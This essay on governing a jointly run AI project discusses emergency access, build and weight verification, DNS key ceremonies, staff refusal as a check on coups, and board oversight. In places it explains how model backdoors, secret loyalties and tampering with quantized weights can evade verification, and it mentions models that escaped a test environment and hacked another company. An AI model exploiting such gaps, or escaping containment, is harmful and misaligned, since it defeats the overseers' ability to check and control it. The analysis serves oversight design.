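Any system that requires approval for access needs another way in when the approval process fails. In a joint AI project, a fault might make the approval check reject valid signatures, several key-holders might be unreachable during a war, or the model might do damage before six governments can meet. Engineers call the usual solution "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm.

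Nuclear forces have several such routes. If the president is dead, the duty officer can accept an order from the next surviving member of the chain of command. Navy aircraft carry a control system that can launch Minuteman missiles from the air, and the military used it in a 2017 test launch pictured in Blair (2018). Each route keeps the force working after an attack but adds people and equipment that somebody has to control.

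The staff usually run emergency access because they are on duty when something breaks and know how to fix it. They are also the first to know whether there is an emergency, so they can shape how officials see it. Blair warns that the launch procedure can rush a president facing an apparent attack into retaliating against a false alarm. A minister whose engineers tell him he has ten minutes to approve a bypass is in a similar position, even if the engineers are honest.

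Designers can limit the damage by making the system much easier to stop than to start or change. For example, an engineer alone might be able to pause the model, while an emergency bypass that changes it would need approval from duty officers of at least three governments. Where possible, the bypass should only restore the last version the governments approved. Every use should alert all nine capitals at once, over lines the engineers don't run. The access should expire within hours, and people who neither took part nor work for those who did should review what happened.

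If changes made in the emergency stay until the governments vote to remove them, one friendly government with a veto may be enough to keep them, as in the three-government example. The engineers would need broad support if the changes expired automatically unless the governments voted to keep them.

Expiry can't recover a copy of the model that somebody has already taken, and a review depends on complete and accurate logs. Alarms also become less effective the more often they go off. If engineers need emergency access twice a week for real faults, and somebody abuses it once in two years, only about one alarm in 200 will be for abuse, and the duty officers will have stopped paying attention long before it comes. The governments could allow emergency access less often, but then some real faults would go unrepaired for longer.

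Automatic expiry can also be dangerous, because the expiring change may be a repair that keeps the system safe. The engineers will say so as the deadline approaches, and sometimes they will be right. Unless the governments have other experts who know the system well enough to check this claim, they will probably have to accept it.

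## The view that verification can replace trust in the staff

Engineers' answer to this problem is to let every governing party check the authorization machinery for itself. The parties would still need experts, but each could employ its own. A faction among the operating staff would then have to fool several outside teams working for different governments, instead of a few ministers who can't read code.

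### Hashes, reproducible builds and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. Two governments can therefore check whether they hold identical copies of a program by comparing their strings over the phone.

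However, matching copies may both be bad. Reviewers read source code, but computers run the file that a compiler makes from it, which very few people can review directly. Whoever controls the compilation could show the reviewers one thing and install another. A reproducible build prevents this by letting independent parties compile the same source into identical files. *Lila* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring such builds, explains that ordinary compilation often produces different files from the same source. For example, the compiler may write the date into the program. Programmers have to find and remove these differences.

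*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) lists the Chromium browser and the phone operating system GrapheneOS among software that already builds reproducibly. It adds that users benefit only if independent verifiers rebuild the software and compare the results, and that very few such verifiers exist. Governments would have a stronger motive than most users to do this checking, but the work is dull and each might leave it to the others.

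A public append-only log, or transparency log, records the hash of every release. With each new entry, the operator publishes a summary hash computed from the whole list. Deleting or altering an old entry would change the summary, and governments can compare summaries to check whether the operator has shown them different lists. Signatures alone can't rule out secret updates, but if the AI system's machines accept only updates that appear in the log, an engineer would have to disable that check before installing a secret one. The staff could still log and install a bad update, but they couldn't erase the record of it unnoticed.

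### Attestation and formal verification

A government that has approved a program still needs to know whether a distant data centre is running it. Remote attestation lets the hardware report this. The government sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes the hash of the program it has loaded, then uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign both the hash and the number. The government checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The random number stops the staff from replaying an old answer.

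The government now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that defeating such checks at the hardware level would probably require specialist security researchers. It suggests that inspectors could identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report wrongdoing. One academic interviewed for the study thought that perhaps a handful of American groups did very good work of this kind, and that they all knew one another. Another estimated that Europe alone had at least 200 serious hardware security researchers. The higher figure makes the plan look optimistic, since a faction might need only one or two of these researchers.

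Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Suppose an approval check should accept any three of five signatures. Engineers can test all 32 combinations of present and missing signatures. They can't test every malformed or repeated message that somebody might send, but a proof can cover them all. The proof doesn't establish that the specification itself is right. MacAskill's note, for instance, contains two different voting rules, and a valid proof could show that the code implements the wrong one.

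### Five parties check an update

Suppose five governments share an AI system and the staff have written an update to its approval check. The staff give each government the source code and an exact list of the compilers and settings to use. Each government's engineers read the source, compile it on their own machines and compute the hash of the result.

Before any team reveals its hash, every team sends the others a commitment, which is a second hash computed from the first one and a secret random number. Without this step, a lazy team could wait for another team's hash and copy it. The teams then reveal their hashes and random numbers and check them against the commitments. If all five teams' hashes match, each government signs, and the system's machines install the update only if it has that hash and all five signatures.

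If four teams get a hash beginning 7c41 and the fifth gets one beginning e09b, nobody signs. The fifth team may have used the wrong compiler version, somebody may have tampered with its machines, or it may be lying because its government wants a delay. The others can ask for its file, look for the bytes that differ and try to repeat its build. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) describes "accountable" builds, in which differences remain but the builders explain and document them. The governments could accept such explanations, but the operating staff would probably write them.

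If the hashes match, the governments know that the program came from that source, unless somebody has compromised all five teams' tools. This defeats an engineer who shows reviewers clean code and installs something else, but it doesn't show that the source is sound. If the source has a subtle flaw, all five teams will compile it and get the same hash, and finding the flaw takes much more skill than running a compiler. The match also doesn't show what the data centre's machines are running. The governments rely on attestation for that, and attestation depends on hardware whose reports may be false.

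The signing device is another weak point, because its screen could show the expected hash while the device signs a different one. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, for example, the signers approved a different transaction from the one their screens showed. A government can reduce this risk by building its own signing device, keeping it offline and checking each signature on a second computer before sending it.

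These checks do almost nothing about a staff veto, since somebody still has to write the update.

### Comparing independent compilers

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued that inspecting a program's source code is not enough to show that the program can be trusted. The five matching hashes, for instance, would be falsely reassuring if all five governments had downloaded the same compromised compiler.

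David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, which relies on a compiler being a program with its own source code. Suppose the governments doubt compiler A but have its source code and an unrelated compiler, B. They first compile A's source with B. The resulting file should do the same job as the A they downloaded, but the two files won't match, because B translates source code differently. They then use this new version of A to compile A's source again. If the downloaded A came from that source and compiles reproducibly, the second result should match the downloaded file exactly.

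A match means that compiler A corresponds to its source code or that somebody has compromised both compilers in compatible ways. Compiler B doesn't have to be especially good, or even completely trustworthy, as long as it doesn't share A's hidden fault. This method suits governments that distrust one another, because each can supply a compiler that the others didn't help write.

A more thorough approach is to start with a program small enough to check by hand and build every later tool from it. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) calls such "bootstrappable" builds a definitive protection against compromised compilers. This seems a little strong, since even the smallest program runs on hardware that somebody else made. The paper also acknowledges that making all the verifiers' own software reproducible is still an unsolved problem.

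### Key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The root key ceremonies that PTI runs are probably the closest working example of this approach. PTI runs them under contract to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, at one site in California and one in Virginia, each with its own seven officers. *Trusted Community Representatives*, which PTI publishes under the name IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority), lists 13 countries for the 14 officers, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Only one officer is American. Nobody directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, may serve. Seven more outsiders hold shares of a recovery key for the backups, and five of them must take part in a recovery.

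The roles listed in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* require at least 13 people at a normal ceremony. Only five come from outside the staff: three officers, an auditor and a representative of the root zone's maintainer. A staff administrator performs most of the steps in the script, while another staff member watches and records any deviation.

Anybody can watch the live broadcast, and the staff publish a lot of evidence afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the computer logs. The longest of the four signing logs is only about 14 kilobytes, so an expert could read it in one sitting. The page also provides the signing computer's operating system and its hash. PTI designed this system to build reproducibly, so outsiders can compile it themselves and compare the result with the published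 copy.

The staff keep some discretion. Under PTI's 2022 procedure, the administrator alone decides how to handle an unexpected event, after consulting the staff witness. If an officer's key is unavailable, the staff force the deposit box open at a witnessed ceremony.

Two emergencies in 2020 tested these arrangements. Davies, PTI's president at the time, describes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* how a safe failed to open the day before the February ceremony. Drilling into it took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic kept most of the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without new signatures, checks on internet addresses would begin failing worldwide in July. It also noted that ICANN had expressly designed the facilities to allow staff-only ceremonies after a disaster.

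On a public mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN went ahead with the officers' cooperation. Four of them handed over their credentials to separate staff members, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). Seven people attended in person while the officers took part remotely. They signed nine months of material instead of the usual three, and ICANN planned to hold the extra signatures until they were needed.

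For that ceremony the staff had more than the three credentials they needed, as well as the safe combinations. There is no sign that anybody misused them, and the broadcast would have made misuse harder to hide. But the staff could meet the threshold only because the officers trusted them, and the threshold is meant to make such trust unnecessary. Under IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), PTI's security staff still coordinate the response to a disaster, following rules that an internal ICANN committee approves. Governments sharing an AI system would face the same choice in an emergency, and would probably hand over their keys too if a shutdown seemed dangerous enough.

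The root zone is also unusually easy to verify. Each ceremony produces a small set of signatures that computers around the world can check, and PTI changes the key very slowly. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, it generated the current key in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Outsiders would have much less time to check an AI model that changed every few weeks.

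### Why AI weights resist this approach

Programmers write the authorization machinery, but training produces the AI model's weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that developers write explicit instructions for ordinary software, while a model learns its behaviour from data. The weights are billions of numbers. Researchers are working on ways to examine a model for hidden aims, but they can't read these numbers as they would read source code.

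Once training ends, the governments can record the hash of the model they approved, then check regularly that the data centres are running the same weights. This would catch an engineer who replaced the approved model with another one, but it wouldn't show that the approved model was safe. The check also doesn't work during training, because the weights keep changing and so does their hash.

The governments might instead treat the training code and data as the source, and repeat the training to see whether they get the same weights. This is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer that keeps only three significant figures adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *DiFR* (2025) explains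 that the order of addition in an AI system can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the system is handling at once. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), these small differences can accumulate over a training run until the final weights and the model's behaviour differ.

Developers can avoid much of this by planning for it. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 1 models on fully deterministic infrastructure, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so the governments would probably have to rely on samples. The staff could save the weights at regular intervals, and each government could rerun a few of the stretches between saves. If there are 1,000 stretches and the governments check 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of catching a single altered stretch. If the staff altered 20, the chance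 of catching at least one rises to about 64%.

Even if a government repeated the training exactly, it would prove only that the weights came from that code and data. The repeated training would also reproduce any backdoor that the data had introduced. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models are much bigger, but they also learn from far more text than anyone can read.

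Security measures can make verification harder. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the filters that remove malicious data secret, and to divide knowledge of the filters between teams, so that attackers can't learn to evade them. They acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few researchers who know how the filters work. A government's verifiers would need to see much of the information that security staff had been told to keep secret.

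### Verifiable training and inference in 2025 and 2026

Banerjee and Aarne still describe exactly repeatable training that outsiders can audit as a "promising direction" for research. *Hawkeye* describes two earlier approaches: switching off the hardware features that make runs differ, or rounding intermediate results so that small errors don't build up. *TAO* (2025) notes that existing ways of making runs exactly repeatable slow them down and add engineering work.

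Researchers have more options for verifying inference (running a finished model). *DiFR* reports that on fixed hardware, suitable software can remove much of the variation between runs. *TAO* handles mixed hardware by accepting results within an error range for each type of operation. If two parties still disagree, they narrow the dispute to a single operation and recheck only that one. If each round halved the disputed part, ten rounds would be enough to isolate one operation among 1,000.

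*VeriLLM* (2025) combines repeated computation with random audits and hides from the computers' operators whether a request is real or a test. Hiding the tests is a useful precaution against staff who would behave well only when checked. The system's designers claim that it can detect any materially incorrect result, but this is their own assessment, and one of its mechanisms relies on an honest verifier.

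Mathematical proofs about neural networks are less dependable than proofs about an approval check. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a test designed to expose rounding errors, in which verification tools gave the wrong verdict 3% of the time. It also reports that in a 2025 competition, the same verification could give different answers on different hardware.

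Allowing for rounding errors can also let tampering go undetected. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights with less precision, to run it more cheaply. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that honest rebuilds of quantized weights differ between computing environments, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences. A rule loose enough to accept the honest versions caught every altered model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had changed. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, 0.2% is about 2.2 million, so somebody might change a great many weights without being detected. The governments could instead record the hash of the quantized file, but this wouldn't show that the file came honestly from the weights they had approved.

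The more environments a verifier must allow for, the more room there is to hide changes. Five governments could reduce that room by agreeing on one kind of chip and one version of the software, but they would then all depend on the same suppliers. Their five matching hashes would be less convincing because the checks would be less independent.

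## The view that the staff are a safeguard and the danger lies above them

Stronger locks and better inspections make it harder for engineers to disobey. Some researchers worry about this because the people who give the orders may be more dangerous than the engineers who carry them out. These researchers would leave engineers some power to refuse, even though engineers will sometimes misuse it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

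Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this view in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, so a ruler who gives an outrageous order risks being disobeyed. That risk would be much smaller if AI systems could do all these jobs and obeyed only him. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had seized power eventually gave it up because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed.

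The need for human cooperation has often failed to prevent coups. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and their leaders all needed human help. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, however, and Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. The need for cooperation seems to restrain a leader only if the people he needs would object to his plans and expect others to object too.

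### The people with the most access

The three researchers think the leaders of AI projects are the likeliest source of secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. When they wrote in April 2025, putting one into a prominent model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. An executive whose AI systems did this work wouldn't need to involve any engineers, and each disloyal model could help build the next. But Forethought also lists government officials, foreign adversaries and senior employees among the possible culprits, so the danger could come from staff too.

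A chief executive can also demand a model without safeguards or monitoring, and say that it would let him work faster or reduce legal risk. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. For example, using an unrestricted model might require several people's permission, and different teams might control different stages of development. Governments might take the same precautions against engineers, but Forethought's aim is to let junior staff stop senior staff. The precautions won't work if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who withholds permission.

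In MacAskill's project, joint approval restrains any one government that wants to misuse the system. It restrains the contractor's managers less, since they direct the engineers every day, and it doesn't restrain the governments at all when enough of them agree.

Forethought describes a similar problem with training AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, because the committee could then stage a coup. Courts don't have this much power, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. Authorization machinery that checks only signatures would carry out a monstrous order from six governments, so the staff might be the only people who could stop it.

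The three researchers therefore recommend that employees keep influence over AI development even after AI systems could replace them, but they say little about how. Once nobody needs the engineers' work, a threat to stop working has no force, so the engineers would need a formal right. For instance, a treaty could require several human engineers to sign every new version of the model.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

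On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced.

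In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. But in Orlov's account, Savitsky changed his mind after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Other Soviet submariners have disputed Orlov's account. Arkhipov also had the same rank as the captain, which must have made it easier to disagree with him, and few engineers will have similar standing with a chief executive.

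Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and ground radar had not detected any. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

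Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that his superiors would have waited for confirmation, because no single warning system could have triggered a nuclear response. Others are less sure, because Soviet leaders feared an American attack in the autumn of 1983 and would have had only minutes to decide.

Strictly speaking, Petrov used framing power. He reported a false alarm as if he were certain, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. If the missiles had been real, his government would have lost some of its few minutes of warning because of his report. It is hard to write a rule that allows what Petrov did but forbids an engineer to hide a real warning from ministers he doesn't trust with it.

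Both stories are famous because they ended well, and there may be lesser-known refusals that made things worse. A frightened captain and a faulty satellite caused the danger in these cases, so they are better evidence for human judgement in general than for the view that staff protect against tyrants.

### An open letter from AI company employees

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The letter warns that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down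 yet, and the signatories don't threaten to stop work.

The letter's website soon listed 1,171 signatories, and Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, cited more than 1,300 on 4 August. A count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. These were about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff, based on rough totals from LinkedIn. In an early copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

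Many of the companies' leaders signed the letter too, so it was a weak test of whether staff can restrain them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support, while Meta declined to comment. Each company faces pressure not to slow down alone, so its leaders and staff may both want a government to coordinate the companies. In an earlier letter, staff more clearly opposed powerful interests. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI.

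John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps establish common knowledge that AI companies may need to coordinate. An engineer will also find it easier to refuse an order if she knows that hundreds of colleagues share her worry. Such common knowledge would also make it easier for a faction to form, but an open letter is public, so the governing parties learn about the shared view when the staff do.

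In endorsing the letter, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory rules on AI. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that by mid-September Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make developers show they take reasonable precautions and let government auditors test their products. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what they would do about AI. The letter may have had little influence on any of this, since the hacking incidents alone would have worried many politicians.

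### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An engineer who discovers a secret loyalty may not be able to do much except tell somebody. Forethought recommends whistleblower protection in case other kinds of transparency fail, but in late 2026 American law gave people working in AI little of it.

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), these laws didn't help the 13 current and former AI company employees who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of his equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

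Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would therefore protect some warnings about dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but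 it was still pending in early November.

California has its own law protecting AI whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a backdoor while repairing something else might not qualify.

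Engineers in a joint project would also face the problem that national laws mostly protect people who report to their own government. The United States, for example, might prosecute an engineer for telling the Japanese government about a fault, even if it would have protected her for telling American officials. The founding governments would probably have to settle this in their treaty.

### Nobody elected the engineers

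The obvious objection is that the governments in MacAskill's project answer to voters and the engineers don't. Some engineers agree. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, says he wants democratic processes, not individual companies, to decide the pace of AI progress.

The engineers may also share an outlook that most citizens don't. According to Reuters, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to do much more than refuse an order. Coxon may have overstated how common the belief is. Only about 4% of the staff in thezvi's count had signed a much milder statement, and The Decoder's *frontier ai developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes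 that the signatories disagree with one another. But one contractor's operating staff would be much smaller and could easily be more uniform.

However, the safeguard depends partly on a shared outlook. Soldiers in stable democracies refuse to join coups because nearly all of them are loyal to the same constitution. Engineers with no principles in common might never refuse an order together. Ideally, they would agree that a few orders are outrageous and disagree about most other things.

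Engineers who can block the project can also use that power to gain control over it. Suppose a week's delay would cost the governments $100 million. A team that can cause the delay can demand any concession the governments would prefer to that loss, such as a say in who runs the project. OpenAI's staff gained such a say in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed.

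### When delay decides the outcome

Defenders of the staff can reply that refusing an order is different from seizing control. An engineer who won't load a new model leaves the old one running, and the governments can look for somebody else to load the new one. An engineer with a backdoor can make the system do things that no government wants. This is a good reply when a delay would do little harm.

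This view fails when the order is to shut the system down. If a model starts doing serious damage and the governments vote to shut it down, the engineers could refuse because they think the evidence is weak. The model would then keep running, just as it would if the engineers had seized control and ordered it to continue. Similarly, in the root key emergency of 2020, staff could have disrupted internet addresses worldwide by refusing to hold a key ceremony.

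A coup can succeed because most soldiers do nothing. On AXRP, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win. A tenth of an army may therefore be enough to take power if it looks like the winner and the rest stay in their barracks, technically refusing to take part.

Staff who refuse an order control the outcome only if the governments can't replace them before the delay causes harm. If replacing them takes two days and they have refused to deploy a new model that isn't urgent, the refusal only gives the governments time to reconsider. But if they have refused to shut down a model that could do irreparable harm within six hours, the same two-day delay means they have effectively decided the outcome.

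The governments could avoid relying on engineers for shutdowns. MacAskill's kill switches would let national leaders stop the system themselves, and Forethought suggests hard-coding off-switches into autonomous weapons so that the switches would work even if the AI model misbehaved. Engineers would still build and maintain the switches, so the governments would need to test them with little warning. But a switch can't carry out some urgent orders, such as an order to use the model against a cyberattack in progress. If engineers are allowed to refuse that order, their decision will sometimes determine the outcome of the attack.

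### Refusal without control

An individual right of conscience would let any engineer decline a task but not stop a colleague from doing it. She would have to hand over her passwords and notes, and she couldn't offer to do the task in exchange for concessions. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 similarly lets medical staff decline to take part in an abortion, except when the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. An AI project could make a similar exception for shutdowns, so that engineers couldn't refuse to help with one.

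Suppose loading a model takes five engineers and 20 know how to do it. If each has only a one in ten chance of going along with an outrageous order, and they decide independently, the governments have about a 4% chance of finding five who will. If each has a nine in ten chance, the governments will almost certainly find five. Individual refusals would therefore stop orders that appal nearly everyone, but not those that trouble only a few. If the engineers all follow one leader, though, that leader can veto any order.

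If engineers had to report each refusal, with reasons, to all nine governments on the same day, it would be harder for them to disguise a refusal as a technical delay or to strike a private bargain with one government. They should also have to tell every government about improper requests, such as the contractor's chief executive asking for unmonitored access to the model. Some reports will contain secrets that one government wants to keep from the others, and it will be tempted to tell its own citizens on the staff to leave them out.

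The governments also need a way to replace people who refuse, but making replacement easy would destroy the safeguard. In the earlier example, if the governments could call on 100 engineers instead of 20, the chance of finding five who would carry out the outrageous order would rise from 4% to about 98%. They might limit replacements to a list they had all approved in advance, and require the same majority to add a name as to approve the order. The contractor's managers shouldn't be able to change the list alone.

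Engineers who refuse should probably keep their pay for a year or two, since Weber was right that few officials can afford to risk their posts. If the payment is too generous, some will refuse because they wanted to leave anyway.

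## How far a board can control what it does not understand

Engineers rarely need to refuse an order if they wrote the proposal behind it. People at the top of an organisation mostly choose among options that their subordinates have worked out, and they often accept the recommendation because they know too little to improve on it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a mathematical model of when real authority ends up with subordinates who have no formal right to decide.

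### A board and its staff

In one example, a board of directors oversees managers and can approve one project or none. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that an uninformed board would rather approve none than pick at random. With probability E, the board learns exactly what each project would bring, and otherwise it learns nothing. The managers learn the same with probability e.

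An informed board picks its own favourite. If only the staff are informed, they recommend their favourite, and the board accepts because it expects to gain something and can't find anything better. The staff therefore decide with probability (1 − E)e. The board's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is the board's gain from its own favourite project. α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain the board gets on average when the staff choose, so it measures how closely the board's and staff's interests agree. The last term, g(E), is the burden of the board's own study, mostly time, and it rises more and more steeply as E increases.

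As a simplified example, suppose B = 1, α = 0.5, e stays fixed at 0.8, and studying reduces the board's payoff by E²/2. Without its own study, the board can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Knowing the answer brings it 1, a gain of 0.6. The board therefore studies up to E = 0.6, where a little more effort would reduce its payoff by as much as it adds. The staff then decide 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

Holding e fixed at 0.8 leaves out half of the original argument. In the full model, staff put less work into finding good projects when the board is more likely to overrule them, so a board can end up worse off by supervising too closely.

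The staff may also prefer an uninformed board. Suppose the board's favourite project gives them, on average, half the benefit of their own favourite. They get that half if the board is informed, but if it isn't, they get the full benefit in the 80% of cases where they have something to propose, which is better. Aghion and Tirole show that staff in this position gain by withholding information that would make the board's study easier. Skilled staff whose aims differ from the board's therefore have the most to gain from withholding information, which they can do without lying.

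All of this assumes that α is above zero. If the staff's preferred option could be disastrous, an uninformed board might do better to reject it. Governments could make it a rule to reject whatever they don't understand, but they would then also reject most security repairs.

### Five boards instead of one

Now suppose that five boards share the gain equally and study the projects separately, and that any informed board can overrule the staff. Each board does all the work of its own study but receives only a fifth of the benefit, and its study makes no difference if any of the other four finds the answer. Each board therefore chooses E so that E = 0.12 × (1 − E)⁴, where 0.12 is a fifth of 0.6, which gives an E of about 0.084. The chance that at least one board learns the answer is about 36%, compared with 60% for a single board, and the staff decide about 51% of the time.

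This is free-riding, and it weakens supervision here more than the number of boards does. If the five boards agreed on the effort that was best for them collectively, each would raise E to about 0.22. At least one would then learn the answer 71% of the time, and the staff would decide only 23% of the time, less often than under a single board. Aghion and Tirole note that extra monitors can improve supervision even without such an agreement if the burden of study rises steeply enough with effort. With the burden assumed here, free-riding outweighs the benefit of extra monitors.

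Requiring boards to agree before they can overrule the staff weakens their control further. If at least two of the five boards must each discover the problem for themselves, one board's study is wasted unless another board also succeeds. Each board therefore has less reason to study, which gives the others less reason too. In this example, effort falls to zero, and the staff decide every case in which they have a proposal, which is 80% of all cases.

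Real boards would do better than this because a member who finds a flaw can usually show it to the others. But the others must be able to follow the evidence and must care about the flaw. Aghion and Tirole point out that staff can sometimes play several masters off against one another. But masters who disagree may each examine a proposal more carefully because they don't trust one another's recommendations.

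A joint AI project might require six governments to sign an update before it is installed. If each government signs because it assumes that one of the others has read the update, this rule works much like the seemingly opposite rule of requiring agreement to overrule the staff.

### Too much work and too little time

A board with more to supervise learns less about each decision. If the board in the first example had three such decisions and its burden depended on its total effort, it would choose E = 0.2 for each, and the staff would decide 64% of the time. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations always give their managers somewhat too much to supervise, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their manager is too busy to interfere. Overloading managers makes sense for a company that wants new products, but it is worrying when the people they supervise could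 leave a backdoor in an AI system.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the board can start its study only after it receives a proposal, and it loses money while it studies. The sooner the project will become worthless, the less the board studies it before approving it. Staff with a project that the board wouldn't like might therefore hold it back until there is little time left. Ideally, the board would look hardest at late proposals, but some will be late because of a real emergency.

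### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board is the best-known recent example of directors who had formal authority over AI engineers but could not exercise it effectively. In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and the investors, including Microsoft, had no board seats. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job.

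OpenAI's board gave almost no details when it dismissed Altman. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of that review, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

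Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

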